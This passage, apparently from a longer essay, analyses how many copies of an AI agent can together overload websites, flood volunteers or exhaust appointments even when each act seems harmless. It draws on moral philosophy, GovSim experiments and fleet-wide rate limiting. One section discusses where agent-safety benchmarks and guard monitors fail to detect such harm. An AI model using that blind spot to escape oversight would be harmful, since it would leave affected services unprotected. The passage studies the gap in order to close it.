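A project can make invalid reports more expensive to send by charging a deposit that it returns for valid ones. In the earlier example, with a $500 reward and a $1 cost of writing, sending a report is profitable on average if its chance of being valid is above 0.2%. A $25 deposit raises that threshold to about 5%. The project would then read about 20 reports for each valid one, where it might have read 500. But $25 is a large sum in many countries, and some students have no way to pay online. If a project offers no reward, volunteers would have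 to risk money to help.

Caps on submissions per person suit applications better, because sending more helps an applicant only if others don't do the same. Suppose 1,000 people seek work and 100 employers have one job each. If everybody sends ten applications, each employer reads about 100, and each applicant has a 10% chance of a job. If agents let everybody apply to all 100 employers, each employer reads 1,000, and the chance is still 10%. Anyone who still sent only ten would have a chance of about 1%, so nobody wants to cut back first. Employers do ten times the reading to fill the same jobs, even if every application is truthful and well written.

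A cap of ten applications per person would return everyone to the starting point, but it would burden people who need to apply widely, such as those with an unusual background. Separate employers couldn't enforce it because none of them sees the applications that the others receive. A single research funder could, since it receives all the proposals for its grants, but it would also have to verify who is applying. Willison points out that an agent with an unrestricted computer could register a free webmail account, which would defeat any cap per email address. A cap per person also wouldn't reduce the number of reports when 5,000 people's agents each send one.

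## Why one copy cannot foresee the total

When a copy sends one of 5,000 bug reports, nothing in its task shows that the other 4,999 exist. It works from one person's request and whatever its tools return. Whether its action does harm depends on how many other copies are running, what they are about to do and how close the target is to its capacity, and the copy lacks that information.

Giving a copy the information it lacks would not be enough. The check a careful operator puts before each action measures the harm from that action alone, which stays negligible however many copies are running. Common safety tests can't expose this problem because they cover one run at a time.

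### What a copy can observe

A copy can guess. Many people probably have a question about tonight's concert, and few have one about a dissertation from 1974. But nothing in the task tells the copy whether "many" means fifty or fifty thousand. Firmer evidence comes only from the target:

| What the copy sees | What it may mean | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| A slow page | The server is overloaded, far away or always slow | When the server is almost full |
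| "Too many requests" (code 429) | The site is limiting this client, or everybody at its address | After somebody has passed a limit |
| "Unavailable" (code 503) | The server can't cope, or somebody is repairing it | After the site has begun turning visitors away |
| A request to wait ten seconds | The site wants less traffic for now | Usually along with an error |
| "Sold out" | The stock is gone | After the last sale |
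| No reply to a message | The reader is busy, uninterested or swamped | Days later, if ever |

A slow page is the only early sign here, and a weak one. In the queueing example, a page still loaded in an ordinary 300 ms when the server was 1,000 copies short of its limit. A copy that visits a site once also has no earlier loading time to compare with. The copies that take the last tables see a normal confirmation, and only later copies see a sold-out notice.

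The signs also arrive after other copies have acted. Suppose 10,000 copies start at an even rate over one minute, the overloaded server leaves requests hanging, and the fetching program gives up after 30 seconds. By the time the first copy learns that something is wrong, about 5,000 have sent their requests. The rest can't use what that copy learned unless the operator passes it on.

A copy could send a small test request first and time the answer, but 10,000 copies would then send 10,000 test requests. Even a clear request to wait does not always help, because some fetchers ignore it. If every copy did wait exactly ten seconds, those told to wait at the same time would also return at the same time.

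### A correct forecast passes every time

Suppose the operator's check allows an action if the copy predicts harm below a fixed limit. A limit of half an hour of a volunteer's time seems fair for a report of a possible flaw, and a bug report that takes 15 minutes to assess would pass. All 5,000 reports pass, and the volunteers face 1,250 hours of work.

The operator would have to lower the limit to 7.2 seconds per report to keep the total to ten hours. No copy could then report anything, even on a day when only one copy had found a bug. The right limit for one copy is the total harm the operator will accept divided by the number of copies acting, so nobody can set it without knowing that number.

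The check would fail even with better forecasting, because the copy predicts only the difference its own action makes. If 9,999 other copies are about to open the museum's page, the site will go down whether or not this copy opens it too. A copy that knew everything about the others would correctly predict that its own visit changes almost nothing, so the visit would pass the check.

### Safety tests judge one run at a time

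A trajectory is the full record of one agent's run: the user's request, the agent's tool calls, what the tools returned and the agent's answers. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 trajectories, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, averaging nine turns. A generator wrote most of the content by simulating users, tools and replies, and five people then audited the whole set. In some trajectories, a danger appears early but takes effect only several turns later.

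The benchmark tests models that read the finished record of an agent's run and judge whether the agent behaved safely. The best of them, GPT-5.4, scored 76.7% on F1, which combines the share of its unsafe verdicts that were correct with the share of unsafe runs it caught. It correctly identified the source of the danger in unsafe runs 33.6% of the time. Li and colleagues note that the benchmark doesn't measure how often deployed agents behave unsafely.

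*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a guard model that monitors agents for the same kinds of danger. It classifies risks by eight sources, 14 ways of failing and ten kinds of harm, but none of these categories covers the total across copies. The sources include the user, what the agent observes, its tools and its own reasoning, but not other copies of the agent.

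Two categories come close to covering this harm. "Public Service & Resource Harm" covers agents that disrupt or deplete public services such as emergency lines, which a fleet could do. "Inefficient or Wasteful Execution" covers an agent that finishes its task but uses far too much time or money. It would apply to a copy that follows an endless loop of redirects, but not to one that opens a single page once.

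When a copy opens the museum's page, its record contains a request, a page and an answer about opening hours. That record is identical whether one copy ran that minute or ten thousand did, although the site stays up in the first case and goes down in the second. Any verdict based only on the record must therefore be the same in both cases. A judge with a perfect score on ATBench would mark all ten thousand runs as safe, which would be correct by the benchmark's definition.

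A test for this problem would have to keep the task fixed and vary the number of copies, for instance by sending 10, then 100, then 1,000 of them to a test server of known capacity and recording when it fails. Adding a new label to single records wouldn't be enough. Such tests are feasible, since the bar games and simulated markets described earlier scored whole groups of agents, but those were research experiments with a few agents or a single simulated asset.

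Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Microphysics* that safety research has mostly studied single models and should also study populations of agents. They propose simulating a group of agents under explicit rules and changing one rule at a time to find when a collective harm appears. In their trial, agents read a shared news feed, and the researchers varied the number of likes and the order of the items to see which made the agents converge on the same stories. These agents took one another's output as input. Copies that open the same page don't read each other's output, but varying the conditions until a harm appears would also be a good way to study them.

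### Can a negligible contribution be wrong?

Philosophers have argued for decades about actions that do harm only in large numbers. The best-known example is the Harmless Torturers, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), retold in Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. A machine gives a victim electric shocks, and each of a thousand torturers turns its dial up one notch, adding too little current for the victim to feel. At the end the victim is in agony, yet each torturer can say that the pain would have been just as bad without his turn. A copy that opens the museum's page could likewise say that the harm would have been just as bad without its visit.

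Parfit rejected the view that each person who contributes to a harm is responsible for only a share of it. On that view, each torturer would be responsible for a thousandth of the pain, and each copy for its share of the outage. In his counterexample, four people standing on a platform can lift a hundred trapped miners to safety. A fifth person could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the five divide the hundred lives equally, the fifth person gets credit for twenty by joining, which looks better than ten. But the four would save the miners anyway, so if the fifth joins them, ten people die who could have been saved.

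Parfit proposed that an act which harms nobody can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm others. Nefsky objects that this leaves open which acts belong to the set. If a torturer's act makes no difference to the victim's pain, he can deny that it is one of the acts that together cause it. The principle needs an account of what makes his act part of the set, and of why that should matter to what he does.

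Parfit later gave up the principle. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that nobody ever needs to appeal to what a group does together. A person should choose the action with the best expected result, given what they have reason to believe, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

### The chance of tipping the balance

*Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) develops the expected-result answer in detail. In its example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold. Most purchases have no effect on the number of chickens that farms raise, but one in 25 causes an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected harm is the suffering of one chicken.

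In general, suppose *n* people act, their acts together do harm *B*, and each act also does a small good worth *g*/*n*. One act tips the balance and causes all the harm. Each person's chance of being the one is 1/*n*, so the expected result of acting is

(1/*n*)(*g*/*n* − *B*) + ((*n* − 1)/*n*)(*g*/*n*) = (*g* − *B*)/*n*.

The expected harm of each act is *B*/*n*, the average share. Parfit was right that the average share doesn't describe what any particular act does, but it can still be the right amount of harm to count against acting when nobody knows whose act will trigger the harm. If the harm *B* is greater than the good *g*, each of the *n* people has a reason not to act.

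Kagan then points out that a customer's place in line doesn't matter. If 67 people buy chickens that day, the butcher orders two crates, and he would still have ordered two if any one of them, including the 50th, had stayed home. A purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25.

If a site rents an extra server for every 5,000 visits, each visit has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a rental, so its expected cost is one five-thousandth of a server's rent. That holds whether 20,000 or a million copies are running, as long as the copy doesn't know the exact count.

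An outage is different, because a site can go down only once. Suppose the museum's site fails if 5,000 or more copies open it in the same minute, and that the outage costs other people 100 hours in total. A copy's visit matters only if exactly 4,999 others come. The expected harm then depends heavily on what the copy believes about their number:

| Number of other copies, as far as this copy knows | Chance that its visit tips the balance | Expected harm of the visit |
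|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 9,999, all equally likely | 1 in 10,000 | 36 seconds |
| About 5,000, with a standard deviation of 100 | about 1 in 250 | 24 minutes |
| About 2,000, with a standard deviation of 100 | practically zero | practically zero |
| About 9,000, with a standard deviation of 100 | practically zero | practically zero |

A copy with no idea of the total would estimate its expected harm at a ten-thousandth of the whole, which is the average share if all 10,000 copies came. It might then sensibly skip the visit for an idle question and go ahead for an urgent one. But the estimate depends on the range of totals the copy considers. If it thought any number of others up to a million might come, the expected harm would fall to 0.36 seconds, and almost any visit would seem worthwhile.

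With 9,000 others on the way, the site is certain to fail, and all the copies correctly calculate that their own visits do no harm. Kagan accepts this consequence in his butcher example, where he imagines a customer getting a phone call from a group that knows exactly how many chickens people will buy that day. If the customer learns that the total will be 67 with his purchase, the expected harm of buying is zero, and the argument gives him no reason to refrain. An operator that told each copy only the size of the fleet would put every copy in that customer's position.

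### How much knowledge defeats the argument

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people often know enough that the expected harm of one more act is practically zero. In one of his examples, quoted in Hedden's *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, a man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print more only if he sold over 18,000, so there is practically no chance that one more sale will reach the tipping point.

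Hedden agrees about the T-shirts but doubts that many cases are like them. The conclusion requires knowing both the tipping point and the usual number of sales. Knowing that the seller has some slack isn't enough, because slack moves the tipping point without removing it, and a rarer effect is usually a larger one. A website's cache is this kind of slack. A copy that knows the museum has a cache still knows little about how close the museum's server is to its limit.

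Hedden adds that better information usually lowers the expected harm of one act, as it does for copies that know 9,000 others are coming. The exception is the rare case where the total really is near the tipping point.

Another difficulty is that other copies keep arriving. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, reports Budolfson's argument that if one car trip pushes emissions over a limit, other people's trips would have done so an instant later. When 10,000 copies arrive evenly over a minute, one comes every 6 ms, so a copy that stays away delays the outage by about 6 ms. It prevents the outage only if the arrivals stop right at the limit.

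Nefsky also thinks that the expected-value argument fails even if its calculations are correct. She compares Ms. Lavish, who drives a large car for fun on most Sundays, with Ms. Green, who rarely travels but occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. One drive by each woman can produce the same emissions and the same pleasure. If the expected harm makes one of Ms. Lavish's drives wrong, it makes one of Ms. Green's wrong too, which is hard to believe.

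A calculation made for one visit gives the same result whether the operator runs ten copies or ten thousand, if the copies have the same information and their users gain as much. Any rule based on that calculation and strict enough to restrain the large fleet would also stop the small one, which could never have harmed the site.

Kagan and Nefsky also disagree about harms with no visible tipping point. Kagan claims that a series of steps can't lead from no pain to agony if the victim feels no difference at any step. If the victim were asked after each step whether he was in pain, he would say no at the start and yes at the end, so his answer must change at some step. Nefsky replies that a tiny change in a cause need not change the harm. One person's emissions might raise the sea by a trillionth of a meter without making any flood worse. *Difference‐Making Under Metaphysical Indeterminacy*,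 in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, also holds that some harms have no sharp cutoff.

This dispute matters less for agents than it might seem, because an agent that books a restaurant's last table or a clinic's last appointment leaves none for the next person. Slow websites are the closest case to the torturers' dial. In the earlier example of an overloaded server, one extra request early in the hour delays about 200,000 later ones by 20 ms each, more than an hour in total. Nobody notices 20 ms, but every visitor gives up waiting at some point, so the extra delay probably makes a few of them leave.

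### Who knows the total

No single party has all the information a copy would need to foresee the harm: the target's capacity, the traffic already on its way from people and other agents, and how many other copies will act before the effects show.

The operator can count its own copies and see where they are going if it keeps one record for the whole fleet. The site's owner sees all the arriving requests but often can't tell which come from the same fleet, and many owners learn their server's capacity only when the server fails. Neither can see other operators' copies until they arrive. A volunteer with a full mailbox can't tell how many more agents are writing.

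The operator can also decide for every copy at once, which no copy can do. Parfit, in his 1988 draft, defended looking only at individual acts on the ground that individuals make decisions and groups do not. He thought that what people call a group's decision is just a way of describing its members' choices. That is a fair description of ten thousand drivers, but not of a fleet whose operator can change one setting for every copy. If the operator expects 9,000 visits and limits them to 4,000 in any minute, it prevents the entire 100 hours of harm, though each copy's contribution was practically zero.

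When thousands of people each run their own agent, no operator can foresee the total number of actions. The recipients learn it first, by counting what has already arrived.

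## Asking what happens if every copy does the same

Before it acts, a copy that can't see the other copies can still ask what would happen if every copy in the same position did the same, which is called the universalization test. Ten thousand visits in one minute would bring down the small museum's site, so a copy that applies the test waits or stays away, even though its own visit would do no harm.

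The expected-harm calculation fails when so many other copies are certain to visit that one more visit changes nothing. The test still works in that case because it compares a world in which all the copies visit with one in which none do.

People defend the test on grounds of fairness, and also because copies in the same situation decide alike, so one copy's choice is in effect a choice for all of them. The second reason applies much less to people.

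### How people use the test

*The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) studies when people reason this way. Taken literally, the question "What if everybody did that?" would make it wrong to become a dentist, because society would collapse if everyone became one. The paper proposes that people instead ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, but few want to. The outcome therefore depends on the number of "interested parties", those who would act if they thought it permissible. For the museum, these are the copies whose users have a reason to visit its site, not every running copy.

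The study concentrates on threshold problems, in which a few people can act without harming anybody but many acting together harm everyone. Let *U*(*n*) be the total welfare when *n* people act. Somebody who judges by outcomes compares *U*(*n*) with *U*(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number already acting. Somebody who universalizes compares *U*(0) with *U*(*m*), where *m* is the number of interested parties. In the researchers' model, the probability that this person finds the act acceptable is

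*P* = 1 / (1 + exp[τ(*U*(0) − *U*(*m*)) + β]),

where τ sets how strongly the difference in welfare counts, and β sets which way the person leans when the two worlds are about equally good.

In one experiment, participants read about 20 vacationers who fish in a lake. A new hook catches many more fish. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish are gone by the end of summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will, so his using it would do no damage. When none of the others were interested, 76% of participants found his plan acceptable. When all the others were interested but held back to protect the fish, only 44% did. In a second experiment, everyone was interested, and approval was 51% if there was a limit on how many people could use the hook without harming the fish and 93% if there was none.

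John's own interests did not explain these answers. In another version, he ran a tour boat and wanted to use a new motor oil that would raise his profits no matter how many people used it, but would destroy the fish if many did. Approval still fell from 71% to 42% when the fishermen were interested in the oil too. Users of agents are often in the tour operator's position, since someone whose agent sends a bug report loses little if such reports overwhelm the volunteers who read them.

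Most participants didn't universalize. When Levine and colleagues asked the same people about different numbers of interested parties, 55% approved of John's plan every time and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly at the point where there were too many interested parties for the lake. The gaps in the earlier experiments suggest that slightly more people universalize, 32% to 35%. So perhaps a third of people judge such cases by this test, and its popularity can't establish that it is right.

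### The case from fairness

If the others hold back so that the fish survive, John can use the hook safely only because of their restraint. He takes an advantage that they couldn't all have. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of research on moral judgment, compares universalization to working out what all members of a community could agree to.

That idea also applies to the museum's website. The museum's owner, its ordinary visitors and the users of ten thousand agents could probably agree that agents should spread their visits over an hour, but they could hardly all agree that any agent may open the page the moment its user asks. The agreement has to include the owner, because if all ten thousand copies open the page at once, they treat each other's users equally but still harm the museum.

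Fairness gives a copy the same reason to hold back whatever the others do. This is a weakness when other companies' agents are going to bring the museum's site down anyway, because a copy that holds back leaves its user without an answer and without helping the museum. Some people would still refuse to take part in the harm, but others would call that a pointless sacrifice, and the copy would be making it on behalf of a user who might not agree.

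### When one copy's choice is a choice for all

Copies of an agent tend to choose alike, so if one decides to open the museum's page now, nearly all the copies in its position are probably deciding the same. The likely outcomes are then ten thousand visits or none. On this view, a copy should choose as if it were picking between those two outcomes, and ten thousand visits is clearly worse because it causes an outage that wastes 100 hours of other people's time.

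The dispute is over whether a choice counts as affecting other choices that are only correlated with it. Suppose two copies run on separate machines and can't communicate. Each can press a button that gives its own user $10 and costs the other copy's user $50. If both press, each user loses $40. If neither presses, nobody gains or loses.

Causal decision theory counts only what an act brings about. Whatever the other copy does, pressing leaves this copy's user $10 better off, so the copy should press. Evidential decision theory asks what to expect given that the copy acts in a certain way. Let *r* be the probability that the two copies do the same thing. A copy that presses should expect 10 − 50*r* dollars for its user, and one that doesn't should expect −50(1 − *r*). Not pressing is better if

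−50(1 − *r*) > 10 − 50*r*, or *r* > 0.6.

The evidential argument can therefore apply even if the copies aren't perfectly alike. The break-even point in this example is a 60% chance of agreement, which two copies with the same instructions could easily exceed.

Causal theorists reply that one copy's restraint is only evidence that the other will hold back too, and does nothing to stop it. They compare such restraint to avoiding the doctor so as not to hear a bad diagnosis. Training and instructions have already shaped both copies, and one copy's decision sends no signal to the other.

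Functional decision theory tries to answer this by treating the two copies as one computation that runs twice. When a copy decides, it settles the result of that computation on both machines. The doctor comparison then fails because the copies share the reasoning itself, not a hidden condition that the reasoning reveals. But real copies seldom receive exactly the same text, and the theory has no agreed standard for how similar two computations must be to count as one.

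An operator doesn't have to resolve this dispute, because its instructions cause the behavior of every copy that receives them. Even a strict causal theorist who wrote the instructions for both machines would tell both copies not to press. The theories lead to different choices only when a copy has to decide without such an instruction.

The two grounds for the test also give different advice when some of the visitors are not copies of the same agent. Suppose again that the museum's site fails at 5,000 visits in a minute:

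| Copies that decide alike | Other agents that come regardless | Verdict from fairness | Verdict from correlated choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | Go | Go |
| 10,000 | 0 | Hold back | Hold back |
| 6,000 | 4,000 | Hold back | Hold back |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | Hold back | Makes no difference |

In the last row, the site fails whether or not the 4,000 copies stay away. The argument from correlated choice supports restraint only if the other agents alone would stay below the limit and the copies would push the total past it.

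The test also requires the copies to choose alike. If each copy that runs it holds back only 40% of the time, about 6,000 of 10,000 still visit the site and it goes down. A copy that runs the test may be unusual, so its decision is weak evidence of what copies that never ran it will do. An operator that wants the benefit therefore has to get every copy to run the test.

### What developers tell their models

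*Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave and which the company uses in training, contains something close to a universalization test. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, because its decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices". If 1,000 people ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most are curious or want to stay safe, so Claude should probably tell them. Other tasks are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

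In this exercise, the 1,000 senders have different intentions, and what one does with an answer is mostly independent of what the others do, so the total effect is the sum of the separate results. But visits to one server affect each other, so adding up the effects of single visits doesn't give the total. A copy that applied the exercise to a question about the museum's opening hours would imagine 1,000 harmless people and open the page. It would catch the problem if it also imagined all 1,000 requests reaching the same server in the same minute.

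Anthropic also discusses scale elsewhere in the constitution, for other reasons. It argues against Claude taking dramatic action on its own initiative, such as reporting an operator Claude suspects of fraud, partly because Claude's mistakes can be "duplicated across conversations". Claude also talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Finally, Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one, or perhaps many, of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power needs, and to refuse to help. This last passage comes closest to a choice made for all copies, since the refusal matters only if many copies refuse.

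None of these passages deals with copies that each act correctly but cause harm together. Anthropic's list of factors for weighing harms includes counterfactual impact, meaning what an action changes compared with not taking it. One visit to an overloaded site changes practically nothing, so this factor would even weigh against restraint. The list also includes the breadth of a harm, which could favor restraint if the copy thought it had caused the outage.

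The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its own models, lists "controlling side effects" among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies the same idea to agents, which should fill in details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". A single visit to the museum's page has no side effect worth controlling, so a copy could follow this instruction and still take part in an outage. The instruction would cover the outage only if it applied to the combined side effects of the whole fleet.

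### Language models that share a fishery

Piatti and colleagues (2024) tried the test on groups of language models in *Cooperate or Collapse*. They built GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource that grows back. Depending on the scenario, the agents fish in a lake, graze sheep on a common pasture, or own factories that pollute. Each month, for up to twelve months, five agents built on the same model decide how much to take and then discuss the result. If they take too much, the resource collapses for good.

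The pasture starts with 100 hectares of grass. Each sheep eats one hectare a month, and the remaining grass then doubles, up to 100 hectares. The five shepherds can therefore keep 50 sheep in total, or ten each, because the remaining 50 hectares grow back to 100. If each keeps 11 sheep, the herd eats 55 hectares a month, and the grass shrinks from 100 hectares to 90, then 70, then 30. In the fourth month there isn't enough grass to feed all the sheep.

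Agents lasted longer in GovSim when the researchers prompted them to universalize. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) gives the wording of the prompt. As an agent chose its harvest, it read that the shared resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a stated amount. The simulation had already calculated that amount, which was the sustainable limit. The improvement is therefore good evidence that agents will respect a limit they are given. It is weak evidence that they could work one out themselves, as a copy opening a website would have to do because it isn't given one.

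GovSim also differs from the museum's case because one agent's choice can be enough to cause harm. Suppose four shepherds keep ten sheep each and the fifth keeps 11. The herd eats 51 hectares a month, and the grass falls to 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38 hectares. In the sixth month the pasture collapses, unless somebody has cut back. A shepherd that looked six months ahead would see this harm in its own forecast. The reproducibility study suggests that agents overuse the resource because they can't predict long-term consequences. A reminder about next month is a sensible remedy for that failure. A copy that opens the museum's page has a different problem, because its forecast for its own visit is already correct.

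*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) later used GovSim to study the effect of relationships between the agents, and did not test the universalization prompt. It ran GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-3-32B and LLaMA-3.3-70B in groups of three and five, with five runs for each condition. These models are newer than the ones in the original study but well behind the strongest of 2026, so it is still unclear whether current agents need the prompt or universalize without it.

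### Guessing the size of the fleet

Outside a simulation, a copy that universalizes has to guess how many other copies are interested and how much the target can handle. Copies of one agent will tend to make the same guess, so their errors don't cancel out. Suppose 10,000 people are deciding whether to open the museum's page, and each guesses independently how many others will. If 60% of them expect more visitors than the site can handle and stay away, the other 4,000 visit and the site stays up. If 10,000 copies all guess that about 1,000 others will visit, all 10,000 visit and the site goes down.

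The copy must also decide who is "in the same position", because the instruction to imagine "every copy" doesn't specify this. There may be no other copies that received exactly the same question in the same second, but if it counts every copy that is opening any web page, the total is enormous and the test seems to forbid browsing. The right group depends on the target. For a server, it is everyone whose requests reach the origin before the queue can clear, whatever they asked, and for a clinic, it is everyone who wants an appointment that week. A copy can often guess which group applies.

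### Useful acts that the test forbids

Suppose 5,000 copies find the same flaw in an open-source program. If all of them report it, the volunteers who run the project receive one useful report and 4,999 duplicates. Any copy that imagines this will keep quiet, and if they all do, the flaw stays in the program. The project needs one report, but the test as usually stated covers only the cases where all 5,000 copies report the flaw or none do.

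A rule that involves chance does better. If each copy reports the flaw with a probability of one in 1,000, the project receives five reports on average, and the chance that it receives none is about 0.7%. If the first report takes 15 minutes to handle and each duplicate takes two, five reports take 23 minutes. The rule still passes a universalization test because all the copies follow it, but they now universalize a probability of reporting.

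The rule depends on the number of copies, however, and a small fleet that acts as if it were large can leave a serious problem unreported. If only 50 copies had found the flaw and each still had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it, there would be about a 95% chance that none of them did.

### Ten thousand copies and 200 appointments

The same difficulty is clearer when a good is scarce. Suppose 10,000 copies are each asked to book an appointment at a clinic with 200 openings. If they all try, the clinic fills up but has to refuse 9,800 requests, and its booking system may fail under the load. If the test leads them all to abstain because there aren't enough appointments for everyone, none is booked, which is the worst result for the patients.

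The copies can do much better if each tries with a probability of 200/10,000, or 2%. The number of attempts is then about 200, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14.

On average, about six appointments stay free and the clinic turns away about six copies, so it handles a fiftieth of the requests and still fills 97% of its appointments.

This works only if the copies know how many copies and appointments there are. If each copy believes there are 1,000 copies, it tries with a probability of 20%, and the clinic gets about 2,000 requests. If each believes there are 100,000, it tries with a probability of 0.2%, and about 180 appointments stay empty. A wrong belief about the number of appointments also leads to too many or too few requests.

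The random choices must also be independent. If all the copies used the same random number, the average would still be 200 attempts a day, but none would try on 98 days out of 100 and all 10,000 would try on the other two. Copies that make up their own numbers may have a milder version of this problem, because they could favor the same few numbers, so drawing from the computer's random number generator is safer.

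The random draw also gives a patient with an infected tooth the same 2% chance as one who wants a checkup. The operator could instead tell each copy to try only if its user's case is among the most urgent 2%, but a copy sees only one user and can't rank that case against 9,999 others. Users would also soon learn to describe everything as urgent.

Communication between agents may not be enough when there is too little for everyone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents in a version of GovSim write and vote on their own rules, including rules to penalize large catches, transfer resources between agents, or remove an agent from the group. When fish were abundant, making their own rules raised the rate at which the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points. The advantage disappeared when the fish could not support all five.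 Equal restraint can't save everyone when there are too few fish, just as it can't get each of 10,000 patients one of 200 appointments.

If an operator knew how many of its copies wanted an appointment and how many appointments were free, it could send both numbers to every copy and let each one decide at random whether to book. With the same information, it could instead choose which 200 copies get appointments, filling every place and putting the urgent cases first.

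## Limits that count the whole fleet

An operator that counts its own copies' actions doesn't have to guess the total, as a copy does, and can limit it directly.

A limit on each copy doesn't control the fleet's total, which also depends on how many copies are running. If each copy may send one request a second, 10,000 copies may send 10,000 a second. In the earlier example, 10,000 copies overload a mid-sized site although each sends only 12 requests an hour, so this limit would never take effect. A much stricter limit would make tasks too slow. To hold 10,000 copies to a total of 10 requests a second, the operator would have to make each one wait 1,000 seconds between requests, and a task of 12 requests would take about three hours. It would take just as long with only 20 copies running, although those 20 could each send a request every second without overloading the site.

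### A budget for each target

A fleet budget is a limit on actions toward one target, counted over all copies together. Operators can enforce one with a token bucket, a counter that fills at a steady rate and empties as the copies act. The bucket for a site gains *r* tokens a second and never holds more than *b*. Each request takes one token, and a request that finds the bucket empty has to wait or fail. In any period of *t* seconds, the fleet can therefore send at most *b* + *r* × *t* requests, however many copies are running. The program stores only the number of tokens and the time of the last request. When the next request comes, it calculates

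*tokens* = min(*b*, *tokens* + *r* × seconds since the last request).

The size of the bucket also matters. With *r* = 10 and *b* = 50, a fleet that has sent no requests for a while can send 50 at once. The site's origin server can handle 50 requests a second. People, and the fleet as its bucket refills, send 30 a second, which leaves capacity for 20 a second from the burst. The server therefore clears the burst in 2.5 seconds. With *b* = 1,000, it would need 50 seconds.

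All the copies have to share one counter. It belongs in the program that fetches pages rather than in the copies' instructions, because a model can overlook an instruction and can't know how many requests the other copies have made. If that program runs on many machines, they need a shared store for the counter. DomainTools' *Rate Limiting with Redis* (2013) describes a limiter of this kind, which several of the company's systems could use at once. The company used rate limits partly to avoid putting undue load on outside services. Checking the counter and taking a token must be a single step that nothing can interrupt. Otherwise, a hundred machines could each see that one token is left, take it, and send a hundred requests in total.

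Checking a central counter before every request takes time, and the fleet stops if the counter fails. YouTube's *Doorman*, an open-source program that divides one worldwide limit among many clients, uses leases instead. Each client requests an amount of capacity, and the server grants it a rate, typically for five minutes. The client checks in about every five seconds, so the server can move capacity from idle clients to busy ones. After a failure, a replacement server has no record of the rates already granted. For the length of a lease, it only renews the rates that clients already have, which keeps the total within the limit.

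If clients can't reach any server, they keep their leases until these expire and then fall back to a preset rate, which can be anywhere from zero to unlimited. That fallback limits each client but doesn't cap the fleet's total. If 10,000 clients each fall back to one request a second, together they use up the budget while the operator can't see what its fleet is doing. The safe setting is either zero or the whole budget divided by the largest number of clients the operator might run. YouTube also warns that the system relies on clients to respect their leases, which is less of a problem if the operator wrote the clients itself.

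The operator still has to decide what counts as one target. Counting by web address is simple, but a hosting company may keep hundreds of small sites on one machine, and requests that stay within the separate budgets of ten sites can together overload it. Requests also differ in how much work they cause, so the operator could set the number of tokens each kind uses by how long it usually takes, such as ten for a search of a whole catalog and one for a plain page.

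### The overloaded site with a budget

In the queueing example, people send the origin 20 requests a second, and the 10,000 copies would add 33.3. If a fleet budget holds the copies to fewer, the same model gives these results:

| Fleet budget (requests per second) | Tasks finished per hour | Mean time per request | Waiting that one more request causes others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,500 | 40 ms | 0.04 s |
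| 10 | 3,000 | 50 ms | 0.08 s |
| 20 | 6,000 | 100 ms | 0.4 s |
| 25 | 7,500 | 200 ms | 1.8 s |
| 30 | 9,000 | no steady state | no limit |

A budget of 10 requests a second looks reasonable, since visitors would hardly notice the increase from 33 to 50 ms. Doubling the budget would double the number of finished tasks, but each further request would then add over five times as much waiting for other visitors.

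The tasks per hour in the table assume that the operator gives each task all its tokens at once. If it gave them out one request at a time, in turn, to all 10,000 tasks, each would get an average of 3.6 of its 12 pages in the hour. The site would have served 36,000 requests without any user getting an answer. The operator should therefore reserve 12 tokens before starting a task, which at this budget means starting one task every 1.2 seconds.

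That leaves 7,000 tasks an hour, and making them wait helps only if the rush is short. In his post *What is Backoff For?* (2022), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that backoff, the practice of waiting before trying again, helps with brief spikes but is useful during a long overload only if it reduces the total work. He gives the example of a website with a million customers who each visit about once a day. After a two-hour rush, 14,000 tasks would be waiting, and the fleet would need another four hours and 40 minutes to finish them. If the demand lasted through an eight-hour day, 56,000 would be waiting at the end. Clearing those would take almost 19 hours, and the next working day would start in 16.

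So the operator has to reduce or move the work. All 10,000 tasks would fit if each sent 3.6 requests to the origin instead of 12, and a shared cache or a more careful agent might achieve part of that cut. The operator can also run scheduled jobs at night, when the site has more spare capacity. If people's share of the origin's load falls to 5 requests a second, the fleet can use 25 at the same 50 ms and finish 7,500 tasks an hour. Agents can also look for the answer on a different site, but the copies will probably all choose the same one, so that site needs a budget too.

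For the remaining tasks, the operator should promptly tell the user that the agent can't do the task now. Some users will open the site themselves, and if all 7,000 did the same searches by hand, the load would return to 53.3 requests a second. Most probably wouldn't, which would help the server but be a real loss to those users.

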